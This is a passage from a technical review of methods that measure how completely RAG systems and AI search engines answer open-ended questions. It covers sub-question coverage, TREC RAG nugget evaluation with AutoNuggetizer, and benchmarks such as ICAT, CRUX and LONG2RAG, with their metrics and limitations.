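Missing half of the core sub-questions was probably less serious than it sounds, because the engines' answers were short. They averaged 272 words, and the three lists that Xie and colleagues publish in full have 11 to 13 core sub-questions each. That leaves about 23 words per core sub-question, before any background. A person writing to the same limit would also have to omit some. All three engines had the same limit, so it is less of a problem for comparing them.

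Random errors by the judge would make the engines look more alike. If GPT-4 misjudged 17% of covered sub-questions and 17% of uncovered ones, every coverage rate would move towards 50%, and the observed 12-point gap between Perplexity and You.com would correspond to a true gap of 18 points.

Errors affect the retrieval figures differently. A sub-question counts as retrieved if at least one passage covers it, so a single false "yes" is enough. If the judge wrongly said "yes" for 5% of passages, independently each time, then with ten passages it would wrongly count 40% of the uncovered sub-questions as retrieved. The figures could therefore overstate the amount of unused material, and the 83% agreement rate does not show how many of the judge's errors were false positives.

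Xie and colleagues counted a page as retrieved only if the engine cited it, because outsiders can't see what a commercial engine puts into its model's prompt. If an engine read a page but did not cite it, the audit counts the page's content as never found. If an engine cited a long page but gave its model only a short extract, the audit counts the rest of the page as found and ignored. The first error overstates search failures and the second overstates writing failures, and it is hard to know which error is larger. The split between search and writing failures is therefore less certain than the coverage of the answers themselves.

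*DeepTRACE*, a later audit by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), found gaps in similar data. The team, which included two of Xie's co-authors, could not extract the text of roughly 15% of source pages, mostly because of paywalls or dead links. Bing Chat listed an average of four sources per answer but left more than a third of them uncited in the text.

The coverage figures describe products as they were in 2024. The later audit does not update them, because it measures citations and support. Its closest measure to coverage is whether answers to debate questions include statements on both sides. In August 2025, more than 83% of the answers from Perplexity's ordinary search mode were one-sided, even though they were the longest of the three search engines' answers. Many of the questions were phrased to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace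 fossil fuels?", so some of the one-sidedness may have come from following the user's framing.

### Predicting which answer people prefer

An evaluator also needs to know whether readers care about coverage. To test this, Xie and colleagues used the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train WebGPT, its web-searching system. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, 98% of them to questions from ELI5. OpenAI's contractors took around ten minutes over each comparison. Their instructions ranked the criteria in this order:

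1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information
4. whether it is coherent and free of citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains

Xie and colleagues selected 500 "why" and "how" questions with long answers and left out ties. GPT-4 wrote and sorted sub-questions for each question and checked both answers against them. The simplest metric picks the answer that covers more core sub-questions. Another version combines all three types:

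rating = 1 × core coverage + 0.5 × background coverage - 1 × follow-up coverage

For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 directly which answer was better.

| Method | Picks the answer that people preferred |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 compares the answers directly | 71% |
| Core coverage | 78% |
| Weighted coverage of all three types | 82% |

The seven-point advantage of core coverage over direct comparison is the paper's best evidence for the method. The same model judges in both cases, so the improvement comes from giving it smaller questions to answer. Longer answers tend to cover more, but length probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the wider set of WebGPT comparisons between two model answers, Xu and colleagues found that choosing the longer answer was right only 57% of the time.

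The absolute numbers need more caution, because the 500 pairs were probably easier than average. Removing ties and selecting questions presumably left pairs with a clearer winner. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. If contractors made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each chose the better answer about 84% of the time. Even a perfect metric could then match a single contractor's choices only about 84% of the time, so 82% on ordinary pairs would be almost perfect. Trained scoring models did far worse on the full dataset, where *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports between 58% and 65% for the open models it tested. The comparison between the three methods still holds, since all of them were tested on the same pairs.

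The evidence for the weighted version is weaker. Xie and colleagues tried different combinations of weights on 100 pairs and kept the one that predicted best. An accuracy of around 80% measured on 100 pairs is uncertain by about eight points either way, so other weights might have done just as well. They call the 100 pairs a held-out set but do not say whether these were separate from the 500. If they overlapped, the 82% is slightly too high.

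The gain over core coverage is 20 pairs out of 500, and part of it may come from breaking ties. With about a dozen core sub-questions per list, two answers will sometimes cover the same number, and coverage of the other two types of sub-question can then separate them.

The negative weight for follow-up material is surprising, because OpenAI's instructions told contractors to value extra helpful information above coherence. Perhaps the follow-up material in these answers was more distracting than helpful, or the contractors liked shorter answers. Crowdworkers on this dataset did value conciseness more than Xu and colleagues' experts did. A medical researcher might well have wanted the follow-ups. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the best weights may vary with the user and the purpose.

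Preference also differs from completeness. In 2026, Choi and colleagues tested the method against human judgments of completeness on open-ended questions and found a correlation of only 0.23, compared with 0.47 for their own metric.

### What the weights do to the vegetable answers

The weights have odd effects on the four invented answers about fresh and frozen vegetables. The list for that question has four core facets, one background facet and one follow-up facet.

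| Answer | Core | Background | Follow-up | Weighted rating | Plain coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, freezing losses only | 1/4 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B, broader | 3/4 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| C, B plus cost and taste | 3/4 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| D, freezing losses in detail | 1/4 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Answer B's rating is 0.75 + 0.5 - 0 = 1.25. Answer C loses a full point for its two extra claims about cost and taste, which puts it level with A. A reader who only wanted to know about health might reasonably prefer B to C, but few would consider C no better than an answer that discusses only freezing losses.

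The penalty is this large because the list has only one follow-up facet, so two sentences are enough to bring follow-up coverage to 100%. Longer lists soften the effect without removing it. On the carbon cycle list, with 12 core, 3 background and 5 follow-up items, addressing one more item changes the rating as follows:

| Type of item | Change in rating |
| --- | --- |
| Core | 1/12 = +0.08 |
| Background | 0.5/3 = +0.17 |
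| Follow-up | -1/5 = -0.20 |

An additional background item is therefore worth twice as much as an additional core item, even though core coverage has twice the weight. One follow-up item cancels out the gain from more than two core items. Two items on that list, one core and one follow-up, are similar questions about warming. If a sentence on how carbon dioxide warms the planet counted for both, it would lower the rating by about 0.12. A disagreement over the type of a single sub-question can thus decide whether a sentence raises or lowers the rating.

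None of this affects the simpler metric, which scores B and C at 0.75 each and A and D at 0.25 each. It predicted preferences nearly as well and does not depend on fitted weights, so it seems the safer choice for a new collection of questions. But it gives no credit for useful background.

### Feeding core sub-questions back into a system

A RAG system can also list the core sub-questions before it writes an answer. Xie and colleagues built a standard system that retrieved ten passages per question and wrote about 300 words, then tested four ways of adding core sub-questions to it. They used the same 200 questions, and the system retrieved from the pages that the three commercial engines had cited. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position.

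| Variant | What it adds | Wins against the standard system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition in the query | The model has to think of core sub-questions itself and cover as many as it can | 58.5% |
| Sub-questions in the query | The listed core sub-questions guide both search and writing | 66% |
| Retrieval | A separate search for each core sub-question, then a reranking of all the passages by how well they cover the list | 73.25% |
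| Retrieval and writing | A separate search and short answer for each core sub-question, then a combined answer | 65.25% |

Xie and colleagues round the best result to 74% in their abstract. The retrieval variant also beat each of the other three in head-to-head comparisons. It won 57.5% of the time against the more elaborate one, which answers every sub-question separately. One possible reason is that the retrieval variant gives the model broader evidence but lets it choose what to include in 300 words. Joining a dozen short answers within that limit may produce cramped or disjointed text.

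Answering the parts separately can still be better than answering the question in one go. Rosset and colleagues had tested this on 1,000 of their questions, without retrieval. GPT-4's average mark for its own answers rose from 82.7 to 88.3 out of 100 when it answered the sub-questions one at a time and then combined the results.

The document collection made retrieval easier than it would be in practice, because it contained only pages that a commercial engine had already cited for one of the 200 questions. On the open web, searching separately for a dozen sub-questions would also bring in more irrelevant pages for the reranking step to remove.

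The choice of judge is a bigger weakness. All the win rates come from GPT-4 comparing two answers directly, the method that had matched people's preferences only 71% of the time in the earlier test. Xie and colleagues chose it knowingly, because scoring by core coverage would have favoured systems built to maximise that coverage. Direct comparison was fairer, but it still wasn't an independent test, because GPT-4 had also written the core sub-questions and may favour answers that cover what it rated as important. Xie and colleagues did not have people compare the answers, so the 73.25% reflects GPT-4's judgments rather than readers' preferences.

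## 2024 to 2025: expected facts written and matched by language models at TREC

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write their sub-questions from memory, and people checked only small samples of its judgements. The RAG track that TREC launched in 2024 tested similar automation on a larger scale with far more human checking. Its organisers used language models to extract nuggets (facts expected in a good answer) from retrieved passages and to look for those nuggets in answers. For some queries, NIST assessors did part or all of this work by hand, so the automated and human results could be compared directly.

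The track had 301 non-factoid queries from Bing search logs, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". Systems searched 113 million web passages and wrote answers of up to 400 words with citations. Teams that did not want to build a retriever could use a fixed list of 100 passages per query.

### How AutoNuggetizer works

AutoNuggetizer, the software that Pradeep and colleagues built for the track, turns passages into a list of nuggets and then scores answers against the list. In 2024 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each query, the process has five steps:

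1. Assessors label passages for relevance, or a tool called UMBRELA prompts a language model to do it. Passages that are at least "related" to the query go on to the next step.
2. GPT-4o works through these passages and keeps updating a single list of nuggets, starting from an empty one. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words. The list can hold at most 30, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget as vital or okay.
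4. The software sorts the nuggets by importance and keeps the first 20. This usually removes a few okay nuggets, and occasionally some vital ones.
5. For each answer, GPT-4o gives every nugget one of three labels: support, partial support or no support.

"Support" in the last step means that the answer contains the nugget. It has nothing to do with citations, which the track scores separately.

Two scores follow from these labels:

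strict vital score = vital nuggets with full support / all vital nuggets

strict all score = nuggets with full support / all nuggets

Partial support counts as zero in both scores. A run's score is its average over the queries, and the track uses the strict vital score as its main measure. Unlike the 2003 formula, neither score penalizes length, so only the 400-word limit discourages padding.

For the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", Pradeep and colleagues show five of the automatic nuggets and GPT-4o's verdicts on one system's answer:

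| Nugget about African rulers | Label | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Support |
| Waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No support |
| Exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial support |
| Were crucial to the scale of the trade | Vital | Support |
| Increased slavery within Africa through the trade | Okay | Partial support |

On this sample, the strict vital score is 2/4, or 0.50, and the strict all score is 2/5, or 0.40.

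The verdict on firearms is debatable. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, print the whole answer, which says that the rulers received guns from Europe and exchanged captives for goods that included weapons. Many people would call that full support, and that verdict would raise the strict vital score to 3/4. Strict scoring gives a fact judged "partial" no more credit than a missing one, even when the judgment is borderline.

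The same report includes the full automatic list for this query, with nine vital nuggets and six okay ones. Some of them overlap, even though GPT-4o was instructed to avoid redundancy. One vital nugget is about waging wars to capture slaves, and another is about capturing slaves in raids and wars. A single sentence on war captives could therefore earn 2/9 of the strict vital score. GPT-4's sub-questions about the carbon cycle also overlapped.

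Human relevance labels can also distort a list of nuggets, because passages that assessors label irrelevant contribute none. For this query, an assessor gave the lowest grade to a passage that seems relevant, which begins "Lured by its profits, many African rulers continued to participate".

The same answer scored differently against an assessor's edited version of the list. Pradeep and colleagues show five nuggets from that version, and only the sale of slaves to European traders is labeled vital. The other four, which cover the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors and the lasting harm to Africa, are labeled okay. The assessor found only the vital nugget in the answer, so this sample gives 1/1 on the strict vital score and 1/5 on the strict all score. Five nuggets are too few to grade an answer, but the rise in the strict vital score from 0.50 to 1.00 shows how much it depends on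 which nuggets are labeled vital, as it did in 2003.

### The 2024 test against human assessors

Teams submitted 146 runs, far more than the assessors could read. NIST therefore judged 45 runs, up to two from each group in each of the two tasks, and finished 56 of the 301 queries. For each of 36 queries, the assessors edited AutoNuggetizer's draft of 30 nuggets, which had no vital or okay labels. For the other 20, they wrote the nuggets themselves from the relevant passages, as assessors had done in 2003.

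Editing a draft list took about an hour per query and writing one from scratch took about two and a half, so lists for all 301 queries would have taken roughly 300 hours with drafts or 750 without. The assessor who had made a list also checked every answer for the list's nuggets, without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. With about 14 nuggets per query and 45 runs, this required around 35,000 decisions.

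Pradeep and colleagues then compared the human rankings of the 45 runs with the ranking from the fully automatic process, in which models also labelled the passages. The middle row of the table covers only 20 of the 36 queries with edited lists.

| How assessors made the lists | Queries | Tau, strict vital | Tau, strict all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited a draft | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited a draft | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
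| Wrote them from scratch | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

A tau of 0.887 means that the automatic scores put about 56 of the 990 possible pairs of runs in the opposite order from the assessors, and 0.727 means about 135.

The middle row suggests that having fewer queries explains more than a third of the drop. The rest may come from anchoring, since assessors who start from a model's draft are likely to end up with a similar list. If so, part of the 0.887 reflects the model's agreement with its own draft, and 0.727 is the more independent measure. The 0.727 is also less precise because it is based on only 20 queries.

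For single queries, tau averaged only 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the score and the type of list. At those values, automatic and human scores put a quarter to a third of the pairs in opposite orders.

Suppose the automatic score for one answer is typically off by 0.15, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, the average over 36 queries will be off by only about 0.15/√36, or 0.025. An error that raises every run's score equally does not affect the ranking. But averaging will not remove a bias in favour of one type of system, and the score for a single answer will still typically be off by 0.15.

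### People write the list and a model does the matching

Pradeep and colleagues also tested having GPT-4o match nuggets to answers using lists that assessors had edited. Compared with full automation, this raised the average tau for single queries on the strict vital score from 0.490 to 0.662, and the tau across all combinations of query and run from 0.328 to 0.599. Much of the disagreement on single queries therefore came from the nugget lists.

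This division of work is practical because someone writes each query's list only once, while every new system adds another answer to match against it. An hour of editing is reasonable for a few dozen queries that a team will use for months.

GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors in 2024, mainly because it used "partial support" far more often. These are the verdicts of each on the edited lists:

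| Verdict | Assessors | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partial support | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No support | 57.9% | 54.1% |

GPT-4o and the assessor both chose "support", which gives a nugget full credit, in 23.8% of all cases. Assessors agreed with 88% of GPT-4o's "support" verdicts, but GPT-4o agreed with only 67% of theirs. If a developer had used GPT-4o's verdicts to list the nuggets missing from answers, assessors would have considered about one in six of those nuggets fully present.

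Some of this may not be GPT-4o's error. Only one assessor matched each answer, and Pradeep and colleagues say they do not know how much two assessors would have disagreed.

### Longer questions and a second score in 2025

In 2025 the track replaced short queries with narratives, which are requests of two or three sentences, like the one about sport and society. The organisers found it too cumbersome to have people write them, so they used an automated process to generate them from clusters of related queries, such as "Are professional athletes overpaid?". NIST assessed 22 of the 105 narratives.

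Upadhyay and colleagues describe a revised AutoNuggetizer in which four language models proposed nuggets independently, and GPT-4.1 merged their lists and matched the nuggets to answers. The track also added a coarser score based on sub-narratives, the smaller topics within each narrative, such as "Athlete compensation issues". An assessor or GPT-4.1 assigned each nugget to one sub-narrative, adding a new one if none on the list fit.

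sub-narrative coverage = sub-narratives with at least one fully supported nugget / all sub-narratives

The organisers' example has five nuggets for the sports narrative:

| Nugget | Label | Sub-narrative | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athletes' pay is unequal and controversial | Vital | Compensation | Support |
| The Olympics and World Cup foster national pride | Vital | Culture | Partial support |
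| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business | Partial support |
| Sport builds social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Society | Support |
| Leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | Business | No support |

The strict vital score is 1/3, because the answer fully contains only one vital nugget, the one on pay. Sub-narrative coverage is 2/4, because the answer also covers the topic of society through an okay nugget, which does not count towards the strict vital score.

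Sub-narrative coverage will generally be higher than the share of nuggets an answer contains, because one nugget is enough to cover a topic. Suppose an answer has a 39% chance of containing any given nugget, independently of the others. On average, it will then cover 63% of topics with two nuggets (1 - 0.61²) and 77% of topics with three. A system can therefore cover most of the topics while leaving out most of the vital facts.

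The two scores can also rank systems differently. Of the 20 runs that assessors scored entirely by hand, uema2lab_B4 came third on the strict vital score, with 0.33, but ninth on sub-narrative coverage, with 0.55. The run auto_plan had a lower strict vital score, 0.29, but covered more of the sub-narratives, 0.62. Apparently, uema2lab_B4 gave more of the important facts on fewer topics. A reader who wants an overview rather than detail might prefer auto_plan.

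### One run under four scoring methods

The top run under fully human scoring was Kun-Third, from a team at RMIT University in Melbourne. Upadhyay and colleagues scored the same answers in four ways, replacing people with models one task at a time:

| Relevance labels | Nugget list | Matching | Strict vital | Sub-narrative coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Models, then edited by people | People | 0.39 | 0.70 |
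| People | Models, then edited by people | GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| People | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Models | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Automating the matching changed the strict vital score the most, raising it by 0.09. Dropping the human edits added another 0.01, and using automatic relevance labels lowered the score by 0.06. The fully automatic score of 0.43 is closer to the human score than the two partly automatic scores are, but only because these changes partly cancelled out. This run therefore does not show that full automation is the most accurate option.

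Models do not reproduce individual relevance labels well. In a separate 2025 task, the best submission matched the assessors' grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, for only 34% of passages. Agreement was probably higher on whether a passage scores at least 1, which is all that nugget extraction requires.

Automatic matching raised the strict vital score of all 20 runs that assessors had scored by hand, by an average of 0.09 and a range of 0.03 to 0.16. In 2024, the model had been stricter than the assessors. The reversal is hard to explain because the model, the type of question and the lists had all changed. Pradeep and colleagues had warned that a different model or prompt might behave differently. There is therefore no standard correction for converting automatic scores to human ones.

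An absolute score means little unless the reader knows the method that produced it. For example, the run IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 scored 0.41 with automatic nuggets and human relevance labels, but only 0.29 under human scoring. Kun-Third scored 0.39 under human scoring, so comparing that score with the 0.41 would wrongly rank the IDACCS run higher. A developer who compares their own AutoNuggetizer result with a published human score could easily make the same mistake.

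The ranking was more stable. In the published averages, which are given to two decimal places, automating only the matching reversed the order of 14 of the 190 pairs formed by the 20 runs, and automating everything reversed 15. At the level of single narratives, full automation did clearly worse, and Upadhyay and colleagues again found the closest agreement on the strict vital score when people had edited the nuggets.

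However, full automation made the best systems harder to tell apart. Kun-Third and five other strong runs had strict vital scores between 0.29 and 0.39 under human scoring, but between 0.40 and 0.43 under full automation. *Too Many Questions* (Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of bunching: many automatic nuggets are so generic that any competent system includes them, and LLM judges tend to be lenient.

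They also tested nuggets that a model wrote from the query alone. These nuggets ranked systems surprisingly well on data from the 2025 track, and five per query were often enough across the collections they tested. The researchers suggest that either the narratives were too easy to require retrieval or using language models to develop the topics gave these nuggets an advantage. The second explanation is plausible for this track, because models wrote both the narratives and the first drafts of the sub-narratives.

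Still, using a list of expected facts seems better than asking a model for one overall grade. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) had two open models grade each 2025 answer from 0 to 3 for relevance. The resulting rankings had a tau of only 0.49 and 0.51 with the official strict vital ranking, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems were in the opposite order. A simple formula based on shared words and answer length reached 0.26. The comparison with AutoNuggetizer isn't clean, because the judges were older and probably weaker models.

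### Citation support as a separate score

An answer can get full credit for a nugget even if the sentence that contains it has no citation or a bad one. The track therefore scores citation support separately. Assessors look at the first passage each sentence cites and give a weight of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

weighted precision = total weight / citations judged

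weighted recall = total weight / sentences in the answer

In the organisers' example, an answer has three sentences. The first has partial support from its citation, the second has full support and the third has no citation. Precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50.

A system can raise its precision by deleting doubtful citations. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, did this while developing their system for the following year's track. By their own automatic check, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 while recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted, 24% of the sentences had no citation.

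Kun-Third led on coverage but scored 0.36 on both support measures, which put it 35th of 55 runs by recall. The run with the best citation support, at 0.84, had a strict vital score of 0.06, the lowest of the 20 runs that assessors had scored by hand. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with copied sentences in 2023.

Only the first citation counts, so the assessors' scores are too low for systems that put their best source second. When GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, did the scoring automatically, it gave all 55 runs higher recall than the assessors did. Kun-Third, for example, got 0.50 instead of 0.36. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the model still ranked the runs in much the same order as the assessors.

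### Early results from 2026

The 2026 track had 119 narratives, averaging 83 words, and allowed answers of up to 1,024 words. NIST assessed the narratives in two batches. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, did all the matching, and people also compared pairs of answers directly. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the strict vital scores for the whole track.

| List | Narratives | Median run | Best run |
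| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric written by people, batch 1 | 17 | 0.716 | 0.892 |
| Nuggets written by people, batch 2 | 25 | 0.488 | 0.729 |
| Automatic nuggets, batch 2 | 25 | 0.155 | 0.666 |

The last two rows cover the same narratives and use the same judge, so the difference between them comes from the nugget lists. The median with automatic nuggets was less than a third of the median with human ones. In 2025, replacing edited nuggets with automatic ones changed Kun-Third's score by 0.01.

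The size of the drop also varied widely between systems. One of the RMIT runs, sol-default, went from 0.679 to 0.630, while the run by Irankhah and colleagues fell from 0.461 to 0.077. Length may explain part of this, because longer answers to the same narrative tended to score higher with automatic nuggets (the average rank correlation was 0.72). But length can't explain all of it, because the answers by Irankhah and colleagues averaged 996 words, more than those of any RMIT run. The automatic nuggets may have included details that only some writing models tend to mention, though this is a guess.

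In the human lists, two of the 25 narratives had no vital nuggets, so no run could score on them and the highest possible average was 0.92.

In the direct comparisons, people did not always prefer the answer with better coverage. In the first batch, an RMIT run called sol-research-first covered 89% of the vital items and another, owa-glm5, covered 85%, but assessors favoured owa-glm5 on 13 of the 17 narratives. On one narrative about school safety, owa-glm5 covered 25% of the vital items and sol-research-first covered 75%. Even so, owa-glm5 won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other runs, while sol-research-first won six of 14.

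The answers from owa-glm5 were easier to read, averaging 22 words per sentence instead of 35. However, Zendel and colleagues found that neither the gap in readability nor the gap in length on a narrative predicted how strongly people preferred one answer.

In the second batch, assessors preferred sol-research-first by a margin small enough to be chance. They had written nuggets from the documents before comparing any answers, which may have made them pay more attention to missing facts. But the narratives also differed between the two batches, so comparing the batches cannot show whether it did.

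## 2024 to 2026: who decides what a complete answer contains

The TREC results for 2026 show how much a coverage score can depend on its list of facets, so the source of that list matters. AutoNuggetizer takes nuggets from passages judged relevant. Other researchers have used a model's own knowledge, existing human-written texts, documents read by assessors, and expert-written rubrics.

### Lists written from the question alone

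The cheapest method is to ask a language model for the facets, as Xie and colleagues did. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, compare this with using a human list. Their framework, ICAT, has three variants:

| Variant | Source of the facets | How it matches claims to facets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICAT-M | People | Through human labels on the document that supports the claim |
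| ICAT-S | People | A language model decides |
| ICAT-A | A language model, up to 10 per question | A language model decides |

All three variants first split the answer into claims and search for evidence on each one, either in a fixed collection of web pages or on the live web. A small entailment model then discards any claim that no search result supports. The variants use the search results only to check claims, not to choose the facets.

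factuality = supported claims / all claims

coverage = facets addressed by at least one supported claim / facets on the list

ICAT = (1 + β²) × factuality × coverage / (β² × factuality + coverage)

This is the F measure that TREC used in 2003, with factuality in place of precision and coverage in place of recall. The default β is 1. Counting only supported claims fixes a weakness in the method of Xie and colleagues, which gives credit for addressing a sub-question incorrectly. If the one unsupported claim in the invented Answer B is its only claim about cooking vegetables, its coverage falls from 4/6 to 3/6 and its ICAT score from 0.76 to 0.64.

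To test the variants, Samarinas and colleagues used 50 queries from an older TREC web search track, whose organisers had listed three to eight facets for each query. Crowdworkers marked which facets each answer contained. ICAT-S correlated with the crowdworkers' coverage scores at 0.489, but ICAT-M at only 0.196. One likely reason is that ICAT-M gives a claim credit for every facet its supporting document covers. If a web page covers both storage and cooking, a claim that mentions only storage would get credit for both.

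The evidence for automatic lists is weaker than it appears from the paper's main results. The correlation for ICAT-A is 0.500 there, which would make the model's facets as useful as the human ones, but the appendix gives 0.242 to 0.256 for the same variant across three retrieval models.

People judged about 96% of the generated facets relevant. This measures precision and, like faithfulness, doesn't detect omissions, so it doesn't show which facets the model failed to generate. Samarinas and colleagues also warn that scores may be too high when similar models write the facets and the answers. Their results show no sign of this. Llama 3 70B led GPT-4 on coverage by 0.035 under ICAT-M, which uses no language model for facets or matching, and by only 0.003 when a Llama model wrote the facets. However, comparing models with each other won't reveal a facet that they all overlook.

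*Beyond Precision* (2026) raises the more basic objection that an open-ended question often doesn't specify all the relevant facts. For example, "What are the health effects of coffee consumption?" doesn't mention sleep or anxiety. A language model can supply those topics because coffee is a common subject, but it would do much worse on last week's news or a company's private files.

Checking claims also makes ICAT's coverage depend on the evidence available. The fixed collection, which dates from 2009, supported only 34% of GPT-4's claims. For web search, the figure is 36% in one of the paper's tables and 76% in another. If a search fails to confirm a true claim and no other claim addresses the same facet, ICAT counts the facet as missing.

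### Lists taken from summaries and retrieved documents

In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) start from what people chose to include in 150 summaries, each based on several news articles. In their framework, CRUX, Llama 3.1 70B turns each summary into an open-ended request and a set of sub-questions. The model also divides the original articles into self-contained passages and grades how well each passage answers each sub-question, from 0 to 5. A passage graded 3 or higher counts as answering the sub-question.

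coverage = sub-questions that at least one passage answers / sub-questions on the list

The same formula works for a finished answer. CRUX can also pick out a small set of passages that together answer every sub-question, which shows how well a system could do with ideal retrieval. These are the results for the 50 requests based on DUC-2004, a summarisation dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing the answers:

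| Evidence given to the model | Coverage of the passages | Coverage of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not applicable | 26.7% |
| Keyword search | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Retrieval method with the fullest answers | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Passages chosen to answer every sub-question | 100% | 64.6% |

Ideal retrieval would therefore have added about 20 percentage points to the best real result. But even when the passages answered every sub-question, the answers missed 35% of them, which means much of the problem was in how the model wrote the answers. A stronger model would presumably miss fewer. The human summaries scored 95.3%, which is unsurprising because the sub-questions came from them.

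CRUX also has a score for how much the passages cover relative to their length:

density = √((coverage / tokens) / (coverage of the ideal set / tokens in the ideal set))

Passages that cover half the sub-questions in as many tokens as the ideal set have a density of √0.5, or 0.71.

Ju and colleagues argue that passage coverage predicts answer coverage better than ordinary relevance scores do, but this advantage seems to depend on the setup. In a test with 48 randomly drawn sets of passages, tau with answer coverage was 0.68 for passage coverage and below 0.6 for three standard relevance scores. When they compared real retrieval systems on the DUC requests with 20 passages each, tau was 0.60 for passage coverage and 0.70 for nDCG, a standard relevance score that gives more credit for documents near the top.

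The automatic coverage scores agreed well with human judgments, but the test was small. On ten requests with three answers each, the correlation was at least 0.8, although the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The scores also depend on the minimum grade required. When Ju and colleagues raised it from 3 to 5, average coverage on the DUC requests fell from 50.1% to 42.6% for passages and from 40.4% to 35.6% for answers.

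A summary is a convenient source because its writer has already separated important facts from details. But the writer had limited space and a fixed set of articles, so the list omits whatever the writer left out. CRUX also deletes sub-questions that the articles cannot answer. This removes questions that the model invented, but it can also remove sensible ones that the articles don't address.

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LONG2RAG*, instead take the list from the documents that the model will use to write its answer. Their benchmark has 280 questions, each with five web documents averaging 2,444 words. GPT-4 Turbo reads the documents several times and extracts "key points", meaning pieces of information needed for a complete and accurate answer. The score is

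key point recall = average over the questions of (key points in the answer / key points on the list)

In a check on ten questions, the model found 98.5% of the key points that people had identified, but only about 30% of the points it extracted met the definition of a key point. Most of the others were merely relevant. For an initial set of 560 questions, it extracted 28,611 points, which an automatic filter reduced to 8,457. Four annotators reviewed these, but Qi and colleagues found only two annotators' work good enough to use, so the benchmark kept half of the questions. Those two annotators rejected 44% of the points they reviewed, leaving 2,055, or about seven per question.

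This suggests that a language model can safely propose candidates if a person then removes most of them. Scoring against an unreviewed list would have penalized answers for leaving out material that nobody needed.

GPT-4o had the highest key point recall of the nine models tested, at 0.579. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.663, and only two neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking. Longer answers tended to score higher for some models, but not for the largest Qwen2 model.

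Key point recall measures how well a model uses its documents, but not whether those documents were sufficient. If none of the five documents mentions salt in frozen vegetables, salt is not on the list of key points, and an answer without it can still get full marks. A true fact the model learned in training earns no credit if none of the documents contains it. Qi and colleagues think this is why GPT-4o scored slightly lower than the much smaller Phi-3-mini on a precision version of the measure, at 0.323 against 0.337.

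### Lists written by assessors and experts

Assessors can draw on more documents than any one system retrieved. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes two TREC tasks that work this way, the NeuCLIR report pilot of 2024 and the RAGTIME track of 2025. Systems write cited reports in English from news articles that are mostly in other languages. Assessors read documents pooled from all the teams' submissions and write nuggets as question-and-answer pairs. For each sentence of a report, they then mark whether the cited documents support it and which nugget it correctly covers.

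This procedure follows ARGUE, a framework that Mayfield, Yang and colleagues proposed in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) for evaluating reports with citations. Auto-ARGUE, a later version, has a language model judge the reports but still needs a list of nuggets.

A nugget that includes the answer is a stricter test than a sub-question alone. Suppose the question is "What happens to vitamin C in fresh spinach during a week in the fridge?" and the expected answer is that much of it breaks down. A report stating that vitamin C is unaffected addresses the question but should not get credit for the nugget.

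The list is still limited to what the participating systems found. If no team's submission included a document about added salt, the assessors would have no reason to write a nugget on the topic. A later system with better search could find that document, add a useful paragraph and get no credit for it. Such lists are therefore less reliable for testing systems that did not contribute to the pool.

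Experts can write a list without starting from any system's documents. This suits long research reports, where a good answer may need an argument or a comparison that no single document contains. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes one such benchmark, ResearchRubrics (2025), which uses detailed criteria on factual grounding, reasoning and expression. Systems do not have to reproduce a reference text, because there are several valid ways to answer a research question.

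Such rubrics can include requirements that a list of facts would miss, but their total scores are harder to interpret as coverage. If a rubric has ten items on content and ten on reasoning and expression, a report can score 15 out of 20 while omitting half the content. An evaluator who wants to know what is missing should report the content items separately.

### Linking facets to documents in CoverageBench

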